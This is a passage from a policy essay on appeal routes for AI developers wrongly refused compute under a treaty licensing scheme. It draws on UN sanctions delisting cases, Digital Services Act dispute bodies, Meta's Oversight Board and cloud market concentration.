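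Even a short delay could be too long for the developer in A. When a British bank reports a suspicious payment and asks for permission to make it, the authorities have seven working days to object. That is at least nine calendar days, and the same wait would leave the developer one day before its run. Delay is more acceptable if the developer can get chips later at a similar price. A treaty could require the provider to hold the booking in the meantime.

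The third option is to disclose the evidence to a cleared advocate, a lawyer whom the government trusts with secrets. The advocate can test the evidence on the developer's behalf, but after seeing it usually can't discuss it with the developer. That is a serious handicap if only the developer knows the innocent explanation, such as why an engineer logged in from Shenzhen. In an international scheme, B may also not trust a lawyer whom A has cleared, so the treaty could create a shared list of advocates before any dispute arises. How much a court may rely on evidence that one side never sees is a matter for the appeal against the licensing decision.

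Providers should normally give a developer the reasons for a refusal but withhold the sources, because this is quick and lets the developer respond itself. If even a summary would expose someone, the authority could delay the reasons or have a security-cleared advocate respond for the developer. The authority should have to approve any secrecy in writing and set an end date, because a provider allowed to decide for itself could easily use secrecy to avoid ever explaining a refusal.

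For the developer in A, the provider could send notice on the day it refuses and reasons by the end of the next working day. The reasons would give the rule, the licence, the fact that caused the problem, whether the provider or the authority had established that fact, and the name of someone who could correct it. The provider would attach its calculation and any records about the developer that it had relied on. If the 40% figure was wrong, the developer could send back its own measurements with about eight days left. If the register showed that A's authority had withdrawn the licence, the developer would know on the second day that it had to go to the authority rather than the provider.

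## Appeals against the licensing decision itself

Suppose the reasons the developer receives on the second day point to a licensing error, in which A's authority withdrew the licence because of a false report that a hostile state secretly controls the developer's largest investor.

Suing the cloud provider wouldn't correct a mistaken licensing decision. A court might award the developer compensation for breach of contract, although the provider could argue that the law prohibited it from providing the service. When the EU froze the assets of terrorism suspects, its regulation gave similar protection to banks that had frozen an account in good faith. The court couldn't order the provider to serve an unlicensed developer without ordering it to break the law, so the developer needs a ruling against whoever controls the licence.

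If a national authority withdrew the licence, A's courts can probably review the withdrawal like any other licensing decision. An international authority would be harder to challenge, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN waives it. States' obligations under the UN Charter also prevail over their obligations under other treaties, so a judge who released a sanctioned person's money could put the country in breach of the Charter. An AI treaty wouldn't have that priority unless the Security Council backed it, but the authority created under it would presumably have immunity.

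The UN's sanctions on people linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State are the best evidence on how such errors get corrected. A committee of the Security Council's 15 members lists a name, states give the list effect in their own law, and banks freeze the accounts. The comparison fits withdrawing a licence better than refusing a first application, because someone has to justify each entry on a sanctions list, whereas a new applicant would normally have to show that it qualifies.

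### The Kadi judgments

The UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets two days later. Nobody gave him the evidence or a hearing. He couldn't sue the UN, so he challenged the EU regulation that applied the list. A lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005, holding that it could check the regulation only against the few fundamental norms that bind even the Security Council.

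The EU's Court of Justice reversed that ruling in September 2008. It reviewed the EU's regulation in full, as it would any other EU law, but did not review the UN's decision. It accepted that the EU needn't warn someone before freezing their assets, because a warning would let them move the money. But the EU had to give its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, so that the person could respond and a court could review the decision. The EU had given Kadi no reasons, and so had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property.

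The Court kept Kadi's assets frozen for up to three months so that the EU could repair its procedure, since his listing might still be justified. The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, received his comments and listed him again in November 2008, so his assets stayed frozen.

The second judgment, in July 2013, concerned the quality of those reasons. The Court required a "sufficiently solid factual basis" for the listing and put the burden of proof on the EU. One well-supported reason would have been enough to justify it. The Court considered four of the five allegations specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence for any of those four to counter his detailed denials.

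The Court also set out what judges should do with secret evidence:

1. The authority can't refuse to show evidence to the court on grounds of secrecy. If it produces nothing, the court decides on what it has.
2. The court decides whether security really prevents disclosure to the person concerned.
3. If it doesn't, the authority may disclose the evidence. If it still declines, the court ignores that evidence.
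4. If secrecy is justified, the court looks for a compromise, such as a summary, and considers how far the person's inability to answer the evidence weakens it.

The EU institutions had argued that judges should leave such matters to the UN, which by then had its own review procedure. According to *Letter dated 16 December 2021 from the Ombudsperson* (Kipfer Fasciati, 2021), the Court replied that its own review was all the more essential because the UN didn't guarantee effective judicial protection.

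If B's courts followed *Kadi*, the developer could challenge B's law implementing the withdrawal, and B would have to produce evidence about the investor. This would be a strong legal protection, but it could be slow. Kadi waited almost seven years for the first judgment and nearly 12 for the second, which came after the UN had removed him from its list in October 2012.

Letting every national court do this also raises a serious objection. When a European court releases a frozen account, it frees only the money in Europe. But a developer needs only one large data centre, so one mistaken ruling in a country with enough chips could defeat the treaty's control over the developer's training run. I don't expect treaty states to accept that risk readily. They could reduce it by giving the treaty a review procedure good enough that national judges see less need to step in.

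### What Strasbourg added

The European Court of Human Rights has required somewhat less than the EU's court. *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned an Iraqi whom the UN had listed, describing him as head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. Switzerland moved to confiscate his assets, and its highest court held that it couldn't examine whether he belonged on the list. The human rights court found that this violated his right to a fair hearing. It held that a court must at least be able to check that a listing isn't arbitrary, unless the Security Council has explicitly ruled out such a check.

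*Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) is more useful to the developer on how quickly a state should report that accusations are unsupported. Youssef Nada lived in Campione, a 1.6-square-kilometre Italian enclave in Switzerland, and a UN travel ban kept him there for about six years. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in May 2005 because they couldn't substantiate the accusations. Switzerland didn't tell the UN committee until September 2009, and the committee removed him from its list three weeks later. The Court held that Switzerland should have used what freedom it had to soften the effects on him, and criticised the delay in telling the committee. By the same reasoning, if officials in B learned that the report about the investor was false, they should tell the licensing authority at once.

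### The UN Ombudsperson

Complaints about the UN's listing procedures began in the 1990s, when sanctions regimes multiplied without consistent rules or a means of redress, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024). In December 2009, 15 months after the first *Kadi* judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list.

At first the Ombudsperson could only advise. The committee decides by consensus, so any one member could keep a name on the list. In June 2011 the Council changed the rules so that if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kipfer Fasciati, who held the post from 2018 to 2021, called this rule "crucial to the mandate".

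A case begins with information-gathering, in which the Ombudsperson asks governments for evidence. It normally lasts four months. A dialogue of two months follows, usually including an interview with the petitioner, and then the Ombudsperson writes a report for the committee. Both stages can be extended. In the five most recent cases that the committee had decided by March 2025, they lasted six months and four months. The dates come from Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, and Malanjum (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*:

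| Case | Began | Result | Days from start to decision | Of which after the Ombudsperson presented the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | May 2023 | Stayed on list | 406 | 0 |
| 107 | June 2023 | Removed | 427 | 63 |
| 108 | September 2023 | Stayed on list | 382 | 0 |
| 109 | December 2023 | Removed | 421 | 60 |
| 111 | February 2024 | Stayed on list | 389 | 0 |

The committee rejected three petitions on the day it heard the report, while the two successful petitioners waited roughly the full 60 days in which members could object. It is odd that a rule meant to protect petitioners made the successful ones wait longer, but the rule is much better than giving each member a veto.

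By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases through this procedure and granted 72 (69%), removing 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. It removed another entry in June 2025, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

The 69% figure can't be read as the share of listings that were mistakes, since people with a good case are presumably more likely to petition. The Ombudsperson also asks whether there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today, so a person who did support Al-Qaida but later gave it up can succeed. Malanjum said in 2024 that this isn't a review of the original decision. A present-day test works well enough for a developer that wants its licence back, but it would be less useful to one seeking compensation for the months it lost.

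Some listings rested on bad information that no bank could have discovered by checking the list carefully. In one case from 2021, Kipfer Fasciati found that the allegations came entirely from intelligence services, which repeated claims that the petitioner's own country had investigated and failed to confirm. The services had attributed a government's military training camp to Al-Qaida. In another case, at least some of the evidence came from torture. A third petitioner was supposedly supporting Al-Qaida at home, but he had left the country four years earlier and received asylum elsewhere.

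### How independent is it?

All three people who had served as Ombudsperson by 2021 complained that the post lacked institutional independence. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract and depends on the UN Secretariat for staff and money. In the winter of 2024–25 the contract became less secure, because the UN couldn't guarantee funding for longer periods. The UN's cash shortage also slowed the translation of petitions and reports, and forced Malanjum to cancel an interview with a petitioner, which extended the case by two months.

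Vacancies have done more damage. When the second Ombudsperson left in 2017, the post stayed empty for almost a year and every pending case stopped. Kipfer Fasciati gave six months' notice in 2021 but still had no successor the day before leaving. Some committee members had rejected a proposal to let the office's legal officer keep cases moving. One petitioner's lawyer was considering a lawsuit like Kadi's if the gap delayed the case. Malanjum also resigned, effective October 2025. According to NEB's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson*, the new Ombudsperson is Vera Ngassa, a Cameroonian judge.

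The UN has addressed some of the criticism. The Secretariat agreed to involve the Ombudsperson in hiring the office's staff, and Malanjum acknowledged that it had become more willing to let the Ombudsperson manage them, but he thought these measures left the structural problems unsolved. In 2024 the Security Council asked the Secretariat to strengthen the office's capacity and let petitioners see the Ombudsperson's report with only security-sensitive passages removed. Despite the criticism, Kipfer Fasciati considered the procedure "robust and effective" at protecting the core elements of fairness.

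That judgment seems fair to me for individual cases. The office is weaker as an institution, because the governments whose decisions it reviews also decide whether it continues. Its mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The Council can also bypass the procedure when it has a political reason to take someone off the list quickly. In 2025 it removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister by resolution, as Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* reports. A developer backed by a powerful government might get its licence back the same way, while a smaller one waited for the review.

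The Ombudsperson covers only the list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida. People on the UN's other lists, including the Iraqi one in *Al-Dulimi*, must apply to the Focal Point for Delisting, an office the Council set up within the Secretariat in 2006 to receive requests. In November 2024 these lists contained 414 people and 104 organisations, according to the UN General Assembly's *Proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024).

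The Council voted unanimously in July 2024 to strengthen the Focal Point (United Nations, 2024). Under the new procedure, an appointee from outside the Secretariat gathers evidence, deals with petitioners, reports to the committees, and handles complaints of mistaken identity for every list. But the procedure starts only once the Secretary-General makes the appointment, and the UN's budget advisers recommended two posts instead of the three requested. The Council took 18 years to improve the procedure for these lists, and a treaty that left review for later could end up with a similar gap.

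### Ten days against fourteen months

The developer appeals on day 2. The table compares the developer's booking with a review that takes as long as case 109 did and with an emergency panel that a treaty could create.

| Day | The developer's run | Review at the pace of case 109 | Emergency panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provider refuses | | |
| 2 | | Review begins | Developer appeals |
| 4 | | | Authority hands over its file |
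| 8 | | | Interim decision |
| 10 | Run due to start | | |
| 70 | Run due to end | | Final decision |
| 185 | | Information-gathering ends | |
| 307 | | Report goes to the authority | |
| 423 | | Developer gets its licence back | |

If the review took as long as the Ombudsperson's, the developer would win almost a year after its run should have finished. By then it might have lost its investors, and it would have to book new chips. The review would come too late to save the run, but it could still clear the developer's name, help it obtain future licences and correct the authority's records.

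International bodies can decide much faster when they prepare for it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport sends arbitrators to each Olympic Games, and its rules call for a decision within 24 hours of an application, because an athlete's event may be the next day. The developer's case would probably be harder to decide that quickly than the Olympic cases, which often involve a drug test or an eligibility rule, because it depends on who secretly controls an investor, and the evidence may belong to a foreign intelligence service.

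Getting that evidence in two days would be difficult. In two cases that finished in 2024, seven states never answered the Ombudsperson's requests. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements on classified information, which at least settle the conditions of access before a case begins. The treaty should require similar agreements from every member. It should also adopt the rule from *Kadi* that if a government won't show its evidence to the panel, the panel decides without it. This would sometimes force a government to choose between exposing a source to the panel and letting a suspect developer train.

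A hearing before the withdrawal would be better still. The Court of Justice excused the EU from warning Kadi because he could have moved his money. A developer whose run hasn't started can't hide 4,000 chips that are still in the provider's data centre. The authority could therefore give the developer two or three weeks to answer the report before withdrawing the licence, and forbid the provider to start the run in the meantime. Once a run is under way, the case for acting without warning is stronger, because the developer could copy the partly trained model, so the authority should be able to pause the run first and hear the developer afterwards.

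### Interim relief when the danger may be real

On day 8, the panel would have to decide on interim relief before knowing whether the report was true. Courts usually consider how strong the case looks, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and how harmful each possible mistake would be.

Let q be the panel's estimate of the probability that the withdrawal was right. Let H be the expected harm if a developer that should have lost its licence completes the run, and D the harm to a wrongly excluded developer that has to wait. If the panel counts only these harms, it should let the run go ahead when:

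q × H < (1 − q) × D

With the invented figures used earlier, $250 million for H and $40 million for D, the cut-off is 40 ÷ 290, or about 14%. The panel could restore access if it thought the report was less likely than that to be true. If the run could do $10 billion of harm, the cut-off would fall to 0.4%. Hardly any developer could prove its innocence to that standard in a week, so a panel that took severe harm seriously would almost never restore full access.

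It could instead require only that the provider hold the chips without letting the developer use them. This creates no risk of a dangerous model, but at $2.50 per chip-hour, 4,000 idle chips cost $240,000 a day. A two-week hold would cost about $3.4 million, while a hold as long as case 109 would cost $101 million, seven times the price of the whole order. Holding the chips makes sense only if the review is quick. During a longer review, the provider could rent them to others and owe the developer the next available cluster at the same price.

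The authority should pay for the hold if it loses the appeal. If the developer had to pay in advance, a university group or small company might be unable to appeal. A developer that loses could repay the cost afterwards, although some would be bankrupt by then.

The panel could also let the run start under restrictions. An unlicensed developer may use any amount of computing power below the treaty's threshold. If that threshold were 10²⁴ operations, the developer's run would take about two weeks to reach it, so the provider could let it begin on day 10 and stop it around day 23 unless the panel had ruled by then. The treaty would have to allow this explicitly, because the developer would be starting a run that it intended to continue past the threshold.

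Alternatively, the panel could let the whole run proceed but have the provider block the developer from copying the model out of the data centre. If that cut H by nine-tenths, to $25 million, the cut-off would rise from 14% to about 62%, and the developer would have a realistic chance of relief. The block would help if the authority fears that a hostile state will obtain the finished model, provided it holds against skilled insiders. If the authority withdrew the licence because the system itself might be dangerous during training, keeping it in the data centre may not be enough, and the panel should leave the run stopped.

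## Appeals against the cloud provider's own mistakes

If the developer's licence is valid and the provider has misapplied it, the licensing authority has nothing to correct. The developer needs someone to check the provider's work before day 10, when its run is due to start.

Some application errors are much easier to prove than others. If a compliance officer in B reads a licence's expiry date of 04/09 as 9 April when A's authority meant 4 September, one phone call to A would settle it. Disproving a wrong name match usually takes a passport. If the provider mistakes a job that serves a finished model for a training run, the developer may have to show an engineer its code or logs. The dispute over 34% and 40% utilisation falls somewhere in between, because the developer has measurements from earlier runs but someone has to judge whether they apply to this one.

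The developer could complain to the provider itself, to an outside dispute body or to a court. The provider's complaint desk has the records and can restore access at once. But it shares the company's incentive to over-refuse. It will probably reverse a refusal if correcting the mistake, such as a misread date, removes all doubt about the licence, and uphold the refusal if some doubt remains. An outside body doesn't share that incentive, but may lack the power to make the provider act. A court can order the provider to act, but may take too long.

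### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms access to all three. Article 17 requires reasons for certain restrictions. Article 20, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge the removal of a post or the suspension of an account, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automated tools. If a complaint shows that the platform was wrong, it must reverse its decision "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days.

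Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing, unless the body finds that they clearly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding result. The user may go to court at any stage.

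Users appealed 165 million decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

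The most detailed recent figures come from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, and cover the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. It made 10,285 decisions and took 65 days on average. In the 2,907 cases where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. In the other 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total, the platform never sent the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

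Account suspensions most closely match the developer's case, because the user loses the whole service. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but obtained the evidence in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about a third of those. Some platforms replied that they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile.

Winning an appeal often doesn't restore the account or the post. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions from Appeals Centre Europe about posts that platforms had left up, and the centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Another certified body, User Rights in Berlin, systematically asks platforms what they did. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly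 90% of cases at TikTok, but only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.) The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported an earlier, higher figure for Appeals Centre Europe. Meta had implemented about half of the centre's decisions up to August 2025, counting only cases in which Meta responded.

Internal complaint desks have serious deficiencies too, according to HateAid's *Rights Without Reach* (2025), which tested both the desks and the outside bodies between April 2024 and July 2025.

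| Forum | Can it restore access? | How long does it take? | Can it award compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's complaint desk | Yes | No fixed limit under Article 20 | Only if the company agrees |
| Certified outside body | Only if the platform complies | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | Expenses of the dispute |
| Court | Yes | About 14 months for Nayara's interim order against SAP | Yes, within the limits of the contract |

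A lawsuit can sometimes get results sooner, as Nayara's case against Microsoft showed, but a developer can't plan a training run assuming that its provider will give in.

### Why reversal rates don't measure error

People who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal, so the appealed decisions aren't a random sample. The 30% and 59% figures therefore aren't error rates for all of the platforms' decisions.

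TikTok (2025) put the accuracy of its moderation at 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items that broke its rules. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 49% of the TikTok removals it reviewed over the following year or so. Both figures could be right. Suppose a platform makes 1 million removals and 0.8% of them, or 8,000, are mistakes. If half the people it wronged appeal, along with 0.4% of everyone else, the appeals look like this:

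- mistaken removals appealed: 8,000 × 50% = 4,000
- correct removals appealed: 992,000 × 0.4% ≈ 3,970
- share of appeals that should succeed: 4,000 ÷ 7,970 ≈ 50%

Low reversal rates can also be misleading. If a complaint form is so hard to find that only the most stubborn users appeal, the rate is little evidence about the people who gave up. Counting default decisions as reversals inflates the rate. Users would have won 88% of Appeals Centre Europe's cases on that count, mostly because platforms didn't send the evidence.

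The same problem would arise with cloud providers. If all 58 customers flagged in the earlier invented example appealed, an appeal body that made no mistakes would reverse about 85% of the refusals, even though the check had been wrong about only 5% of customers. Appeals would also never reveal unlicensed customers whom the check missed, because they got the chips and have no reason to complain. On social media, by contrast, other people can see a harmful post and report it.

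### Rented chips are not covered

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which the Act defines as hosting services that also spread their users' information to the public. Its preamble leaves out cloud computing used as the infrastructure for someone else's website or app. A provider that rents the developer 4,000 chips for a private training run doesn't spread anything to the public, so the developer would have no right to an internal complaint or an outside review under these articles, even if A were an EU country.

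A user whose holiday video TikTok removes can therefore take the dispute to a certified body for free, while a developer that loses a $14.4 million order can't. The EU drew the line there because a few platforms control much of what the public can read and most of their users could never afford a lawsuit. But a mistaken refusal of computing power is still harmful, so a treaty that relies on cloud providers would need its own appeal procedure. The outcome would have to be binding, since Meta's record suggests that good faith alone isn't enough.

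### A board that the company pays for

Cloud providers might prefer to set up an appeal body themselves, as Meta did. Its Oversight Board began work in 2020 and includes former judges, law professors and journalists. Users can appeal to it, and Meta can refer cases. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out the decision on the post in dispute and should apply it to identical posts in a similar context. Meta doesn't have to follow the Board's wider recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly.

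Even the binding decisions depend on Meta's consent, because the charter provides no means of enforcement. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) compares the Board to courts in authoritarian states, which rulers may leave fairly independent as long as the courts avoid the matters the rulers care about most. When the paper was written, the Board couldn't review decisions about accounts, advertising or what Facebook promotes to its users. Douek still credits the Board with real independence within those limits and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years.

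Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board at the start and added $150 million in 2022. It has since provided enough for the Board to continue through 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for a particular ruling, but the Board still needs Meta to renew the money. The certified European bodies also depend on company money, because platforms pay their fees. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes that a grant from the Board's trust helped establish Appeals Centre Europe. But the European bodies also have an incentive to favour users, who choose which body to use and may prefer one that often rules for them. The regulator that certifies these bodies therefore has to watch for bias towards either platforms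 or users.

Meta's Oversight Board decides very few cases. In its early years it issued 12 to 16 decisions a year, according to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* (Helfer and Land, 2023). It now takes more, and the numbering in the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* had reached at least 47 for 2026. It tries to compensate for the small number by using single cases to seek changes in Meta's rules. By the end of 2024 it had made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of them, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Douek objects that the Board counts the changes Meta makes but doesn't measure whether they improve anything for users.

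In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account, after Meta referred it. The user had posted threats of violence against a journalist, and the Board upheld the ban. But it found that delays had undermined the user's due process, according to its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. It recommended giving people who lose an account detailed reasons and a chance to explain in writing why they are appealing, and having a human review borderline cases. Members of the public had told the Board that they couldn't appeal at all, or that a machine seemed to have rejected their appeal, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

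A cloud provider's appeals board might be able to improve on Meta's Oversight Board by hearing every refusal under a treaty AI licence, rather than a tiny sample of cases. But a provider that designed its own board could exclude awkward cases, such as refusals it described as business decisions. The treaty or national law would have to define which cases the board could hear and make its orders enforceable.

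### Would audits do more than appeals?

Douek (2022) objects to appeals more generally in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, arguing that lawmakers wrongly picture content moderation as a court deciding one post after another. Platforms make so many decisions, so quickly, that mistakes are inevitable. The most important choices come earlier, when a company designs its software, sets the thresholds at which the software acts and decides how much to spend on each language. An appeal can restore one post without changing any of those choices. Giving users ever more rights to individual review therefore produces what Douek calls "accountability theatre".

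In an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argued that the questions to ask are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error are preferable. Regulators would then examine the whole system. According to a review on the academic site Jotwell, Douek's remedies include systemic audits, more open data, and staff who work for fair moderation and are protected from departments with other aims.

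Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that the choice between examining individual decisions and examining the system is a false one. Individual decisions are part of the system, so someone studying it still needs to know whether they are right. Klonick also worried that dismissing individual procedures could undo protections that users had only recently won.

Douek's argument is persuasive for social media. At just five minutes each, human review of the 165 million appeals in the Commission's figures would take nearly 14 million hours. The argument is much weaker for a treaty AI licence with a high threshold. Suppose a provider refuses 40 large customers a year. Even if each appeal cost $100,000, less than 1% of the price of the developer's order, the provider could afford to have an expert examine every refusal. An audit that found the mistake six months later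 would also be too late for a developer whose run had to start in eight days.

Audits would still catch mistakes that appeals miss. If the provider uses a 40% utilisation figure for every customer, a developer might win its own appeal while the provider keeps using that figure for everyone else. Some customers will not appeal, especially if they expect to need the provider again. Only an audit would find the unlicensed customers whom the provider served by mistake.

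With so few customers, however, auditors can't rely on statistics as they could at a social media company. If they examined 30 refusals and found three mistakes, the provider's long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. They would learn more by testing the checks directly. For example, they could run the name-matching software on the names of every licensed developer's directors and count how many it confuses with someone on a sanctions list. They could do this before the provider had refused anyone.

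The appeal body could also use each case to correct the system for other customers. If it found that 40% was the wrong figure, it could order the provider to recalculate every refusal from the past year that had relied on that figure.

The balance would change if states set the licence threshold near 10²² operations, because providers might then refuse thousands of small customers, many of whom wouldn't have $100,000 to spend. Good software and regular audits would have to provide most of the protection, with a cheap, simple appeal for obvious mistakes.

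### An appeal that could finish before day 10

British construction law combines speed with a binding result. Since 1998, either side in most construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must comply at once but can reargue the case later in court or arbitration. Builders needed this because a firm waiting years for payment could go bankrupt before it won. The developer faces a similar risk, although 28 days would be too long for it to wait.

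A workable timetable could start on day 2, when the developer receives the provider's reasons. The developer would complain that day, and the provider would assign someone who took no part in the refusal to answer by day 4. If the provider stood by its decision, it would send its file to an outside adjudicator on day 5. The adjudicator would decide by day 8, leaving two days to prepare the machines. The provider should keep the developer's slot free in the meantime. This would cost it little, since the booking doesn't begin until day 10, but it might lose the chance to rent the chips to someone else.

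The treaty states should keep a list of adjudicators and assign one by rotation, so that neither side chooses. In a dispute about a workload, the adjudicator would need an engineer who could inspect the developer's code without showing it to the provider. The licensing authority should answer questions about its own register, such as whether the licence is in force and covers the run, but it shouldn't decide the appeal, because it may have approved the refusal based on the provider's mistaken figures. Small developers could afford to appeal if the provider paid the fee, as under Article 21, except when the complaint was made in bad faith.

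The experience of Appeals Centre Europe also shows that the adjudicator needs a rule for cases where the provider doesn't send its evidence. If the authority confirms that the licence is in force and covers the order, the adjudicator could rule against a provider that misses the deadline for evidence. Without that confirmation, deciding for the customer by default would be too risky.

The adjudicator must then be able to order the provider to lift the refusal and honour the booking it accepted. If the provider has already given the chips to someone else, it should have to supply an equivalent cluster at the same price. Restoring access in these cases is safer than restoring it during an appeal against a licensing decision, because the authority still considers the developer fit to train the model. The order would apply only to the run that the licence covers.

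A developer that gets its chips back late will also want compensation. Standard cloud contracts make this difficult. Amazon's terms, for example, have excluded lost profits and limited its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A new customer whose run never started might have paid nothing. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation from providers, including cloud companies, that breach their duties under the Act. But the Act doesn't forbid a provider to misread a licence, so the developer would need a breach such as a failure to give reasons where Article 17 required them.

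Some of the developer's losses are easy to calculate. If it had to rent elsewhere at $3.00 per chip-hour instead of $2.50, its 5.76 million chip-hours would cost an extra $2.88 million. It would be much harder to prove what the model would have earned if the developer had finished it on time.

Compensation would also change how cautious the provider is. Let C be what the provider must pay for refusing a licensed customer. With p, L and m as before, it refuses when:

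p > (m + C) ÷ (L + C)

With m at $5 million and L at $250 million, as before, the cut-off is 2% without compensation and about 3% if C is $3 million, roughly the extra rent. If C is $40 million, the cut-off rises to 15.5%, and the provider would serve even the customers its check had flagged, including the nine without licences. Serving them would be about right if an unlicensed run did $250 million of harm. If a run could do far more harm than the provider's penalty reflected, full compensation would make the provider too lenient.

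A better rule would therefore penalise delay more than caution. A provider that corrected its mistake by the deadline would pay only the cost of the appeal. One that answered late or ignored the adjudicator would owe the extra rent plus a fixed sum for each day lost. The law should also protect a provider from penalties for serving a customer on the adjudicator's orders, if it had disclosed everything it knew. Otherwise the provider might pay the developer rather than risk a much larger fine.

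## Market power and conflicts of interest

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also build AI models, so under a licence scheme they would check whether some of their own competitors comply. The scheme might also strengthen their position in the cloud market, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

The argument that enforcement would entrench the hyperscalers has two premises:

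1. Checking customers costs a provider roughly the same however large it is.
2. Developers will prefer a provider that they expect to stay approved.

If both are true, smaller providers will tend to give up large training runs or never offer them. The argument that hyperscalers would misuse their enforcement duties needs three:

1. They compete with some of the developers they would check, or own shares in those developers' competitors.
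2. Enforcement would give them power over those developers, or information about them, that they don't already have.
3. They could expect to gain more from using it than they would lose if someone found out.

Market dominance and unfair treatment of customers could each occur without the other. A provider that builds no models could come to dominate the cloud market and still treat every customer fairly, while a hyperscaler could delay a competitor's model without gaining any cloud business.

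### How concentrated the market is

Microsoft and Amazon each supplied 30–40% of the basic computing infrastructure that customers in the UK and the European Economic Area rented in 2024. Google came third with 5–10%. These shares come from *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the final decision of an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA concluded that competition was not working well. It found that Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, and that less than 1% of customers changed provider each year, partly because of fees for moving data out (egress fees) and technical differences between providers.

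However, the developer in A is an unusual cloud customer. The CMA found that only a small number of customers, mostly AI developers, rent AI chips, and that these services are not a substitute for ordinary cloud computing. The developer is therefore buying in a somewhat different market, where specialist firms such as CoreWeave also compete. It could probably move a new training run more easily than a bank could move ten years of records. But the CMA judged Microsoft, Amazon and Google to be strong in AI computing too, and considered other providers "significantly weaker".

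### Would enforcement entrench the hyperscalers?

Suppose checking customers costs every provider $2 million a year (an invented figure). A small provider that rents out 500 H100s all year at $2.50 per chip-hour takes in about $11 million, so the checks would use up 18% of its revenue. A provider with 500,000 chips at the same price would spend 0.02% of its revenue.

A provider that small might still need the programme, because 500 H100s running continuously could pass a threshold of 10²⁴ operations within a few months. The provider could turn down long orders to avoid the expense, but that would leave the business to larger companies.

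In practice the cost would rise somewhat with the number of customers. But the hyperscalers would have another advantage, because many of them already serve banks and know how to satisfy demanding regulators, as the newsletter Interconnected pointed out. It predicted that customer checks would make the biggest companies bigger and leave room mainly for newcomers with a powerful backer, as CoreWeave had in the chipmaker Nvidia. It also took Microsoft and OpenAI's promotion of the idea as a warning sign. That is weak evidence, since companies can support a rule both because it helps them and because they think it's sensible.

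Official approval would also be worth money. A developer planning a 60-day run needs a provider that will stay approved throughout, and may pay extra for one that the government is unlikely to suspend. Governments can skew competition further, as the US did in November 2026 when it exempted American-headquartered companies from one of its chip-licensing requirements.

Heim and colleagues expect the effects on competition to be "limited and not broadly significant" because the rules would cover only providers able to host large-scale AI and customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But they also describe the market for large-scale computing as concentrated, and warn that oversight could affect competition among AI companies and American providers' sales abroad.

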